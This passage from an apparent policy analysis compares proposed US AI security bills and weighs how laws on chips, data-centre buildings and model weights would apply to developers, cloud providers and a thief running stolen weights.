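| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Models above 10^26 operations; sites above 10^20 operations a second | Protect weights; report sites; check foreign customers | Commerce and CISA; up to $1 million a day | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Chip Security Act, Huizenga's text | Advanced chips going to or moving within foreign countries | Track or audit chips | Commerce; export-control penalties | Leaders have agreed to put a version in the defence act |
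| S.5054 | Sites of 25 megawatts or more | Publish data on resources | Energy Department and EPA collect reports; up to $100,000 a day | Introduced |
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Models that could do severe harm if stolen | NSA writes guidance | None for developers | Introduced |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Submit to testing | Energy Department; at least $1 million a day | Introduced |
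| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developers | Report incidents; voluntary standards | Commerce | Draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Audits, assessments and incident reports | Commerce can suspend a model | Introduced; Trahan is revising it |
| S.5061 | Models with dangerous abilities | Give the NSA the weights | NSA; at least $100,000 a day | Introduced |
| American AI Security Act | Models that Commerce's rules would define | NSA review before deployment | NSA and Commerce; deployment can depend on fixes | Introduced |

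### The three triggers in practice

Three simple laws could each require strong physical and cyber security. The first would apply to anyone who owns at least 1,000 H100s or their equivalent. The second would apply to the operator of any building with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. The third would apply to the developer of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to anyone else who knowingly holds its weights.

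| Case | Chip law | Building law | Weight law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer trains one model at three rented sites, each with 40,000 H100s | Covers the companies that own the chips | Covers nobody | Covers the developer, and the site operators if they know they hold the weights |
| A cloud provider with 60,000 H100s in one building hosts other companies' models | Covers the provider | Covers the provider | Covers the developers, and the provider if it knows what it holds |
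| A thief runs a stolen two-terabyte model on 32 H100s | Covers nobody | Covers nobody | Covers the thief, on paper |

A company could easily avoid a building law by splitting its computing capacity across sites, as the developer with three sites does. At 8-bit speed, each site has a capacity of about 0.8 × 10^20 operations a second, just under the limit, but together they have more than twice that limit. Congress could copy BIS's remote access rule, which adds linked sites together. The chip law would protect the machines at all three sites, but its duties would fall on the chips' owners, who may know nothing about the checkpoints stored beside the chips.

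A law on securing model weights would apply at every site that holds them, but the developer does not employ the guards at the data centres it leases. It would have to write security terms into its leases, and the law could forbid it from putting covered weights in a building whose owner refused those terms.

A law that regulates data centre buildings works best for cloud providers, because one set of guards, one management network and one team of vetted technicians can protect every customer's model. Under a law that regulates model weights, a provider would first have to learn which customers had covered models. It might not be able to tell, especially if confidential computing hid the weights from it, so developers would need a duty to inform their hosts. The weakness of the building law is that a provider that hosted only weather forecasts would face the same requirements. Risk tiers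 like those for chemical plants would reduce this waste.

The stolen copy is much harder for a chip law to reach. Thirty-two H100s have 2,560 gigabytes of memory, enough for the whole model, and a version with four-bit weights would fit on a single eight-chip server. To catch the thief, the law would have to cover everyone who owns even one such server, including hospitals, universities and small companies. A registry would record who owned the server but would still not show what ran on it, and it would not cover a thief in another country.

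Crowell & Moring describe an AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to be able to shut down their own AI systems, but a developer could not shut down a stolen copy running on the thief's machines. A duty to report the theft within days would help more, because investigators could then warn likely victims, look for attempts to sell the weights, and ask cloud providers to search for the file. The thief could defeat a simple search, though, by changing a few of the numbers in the file.
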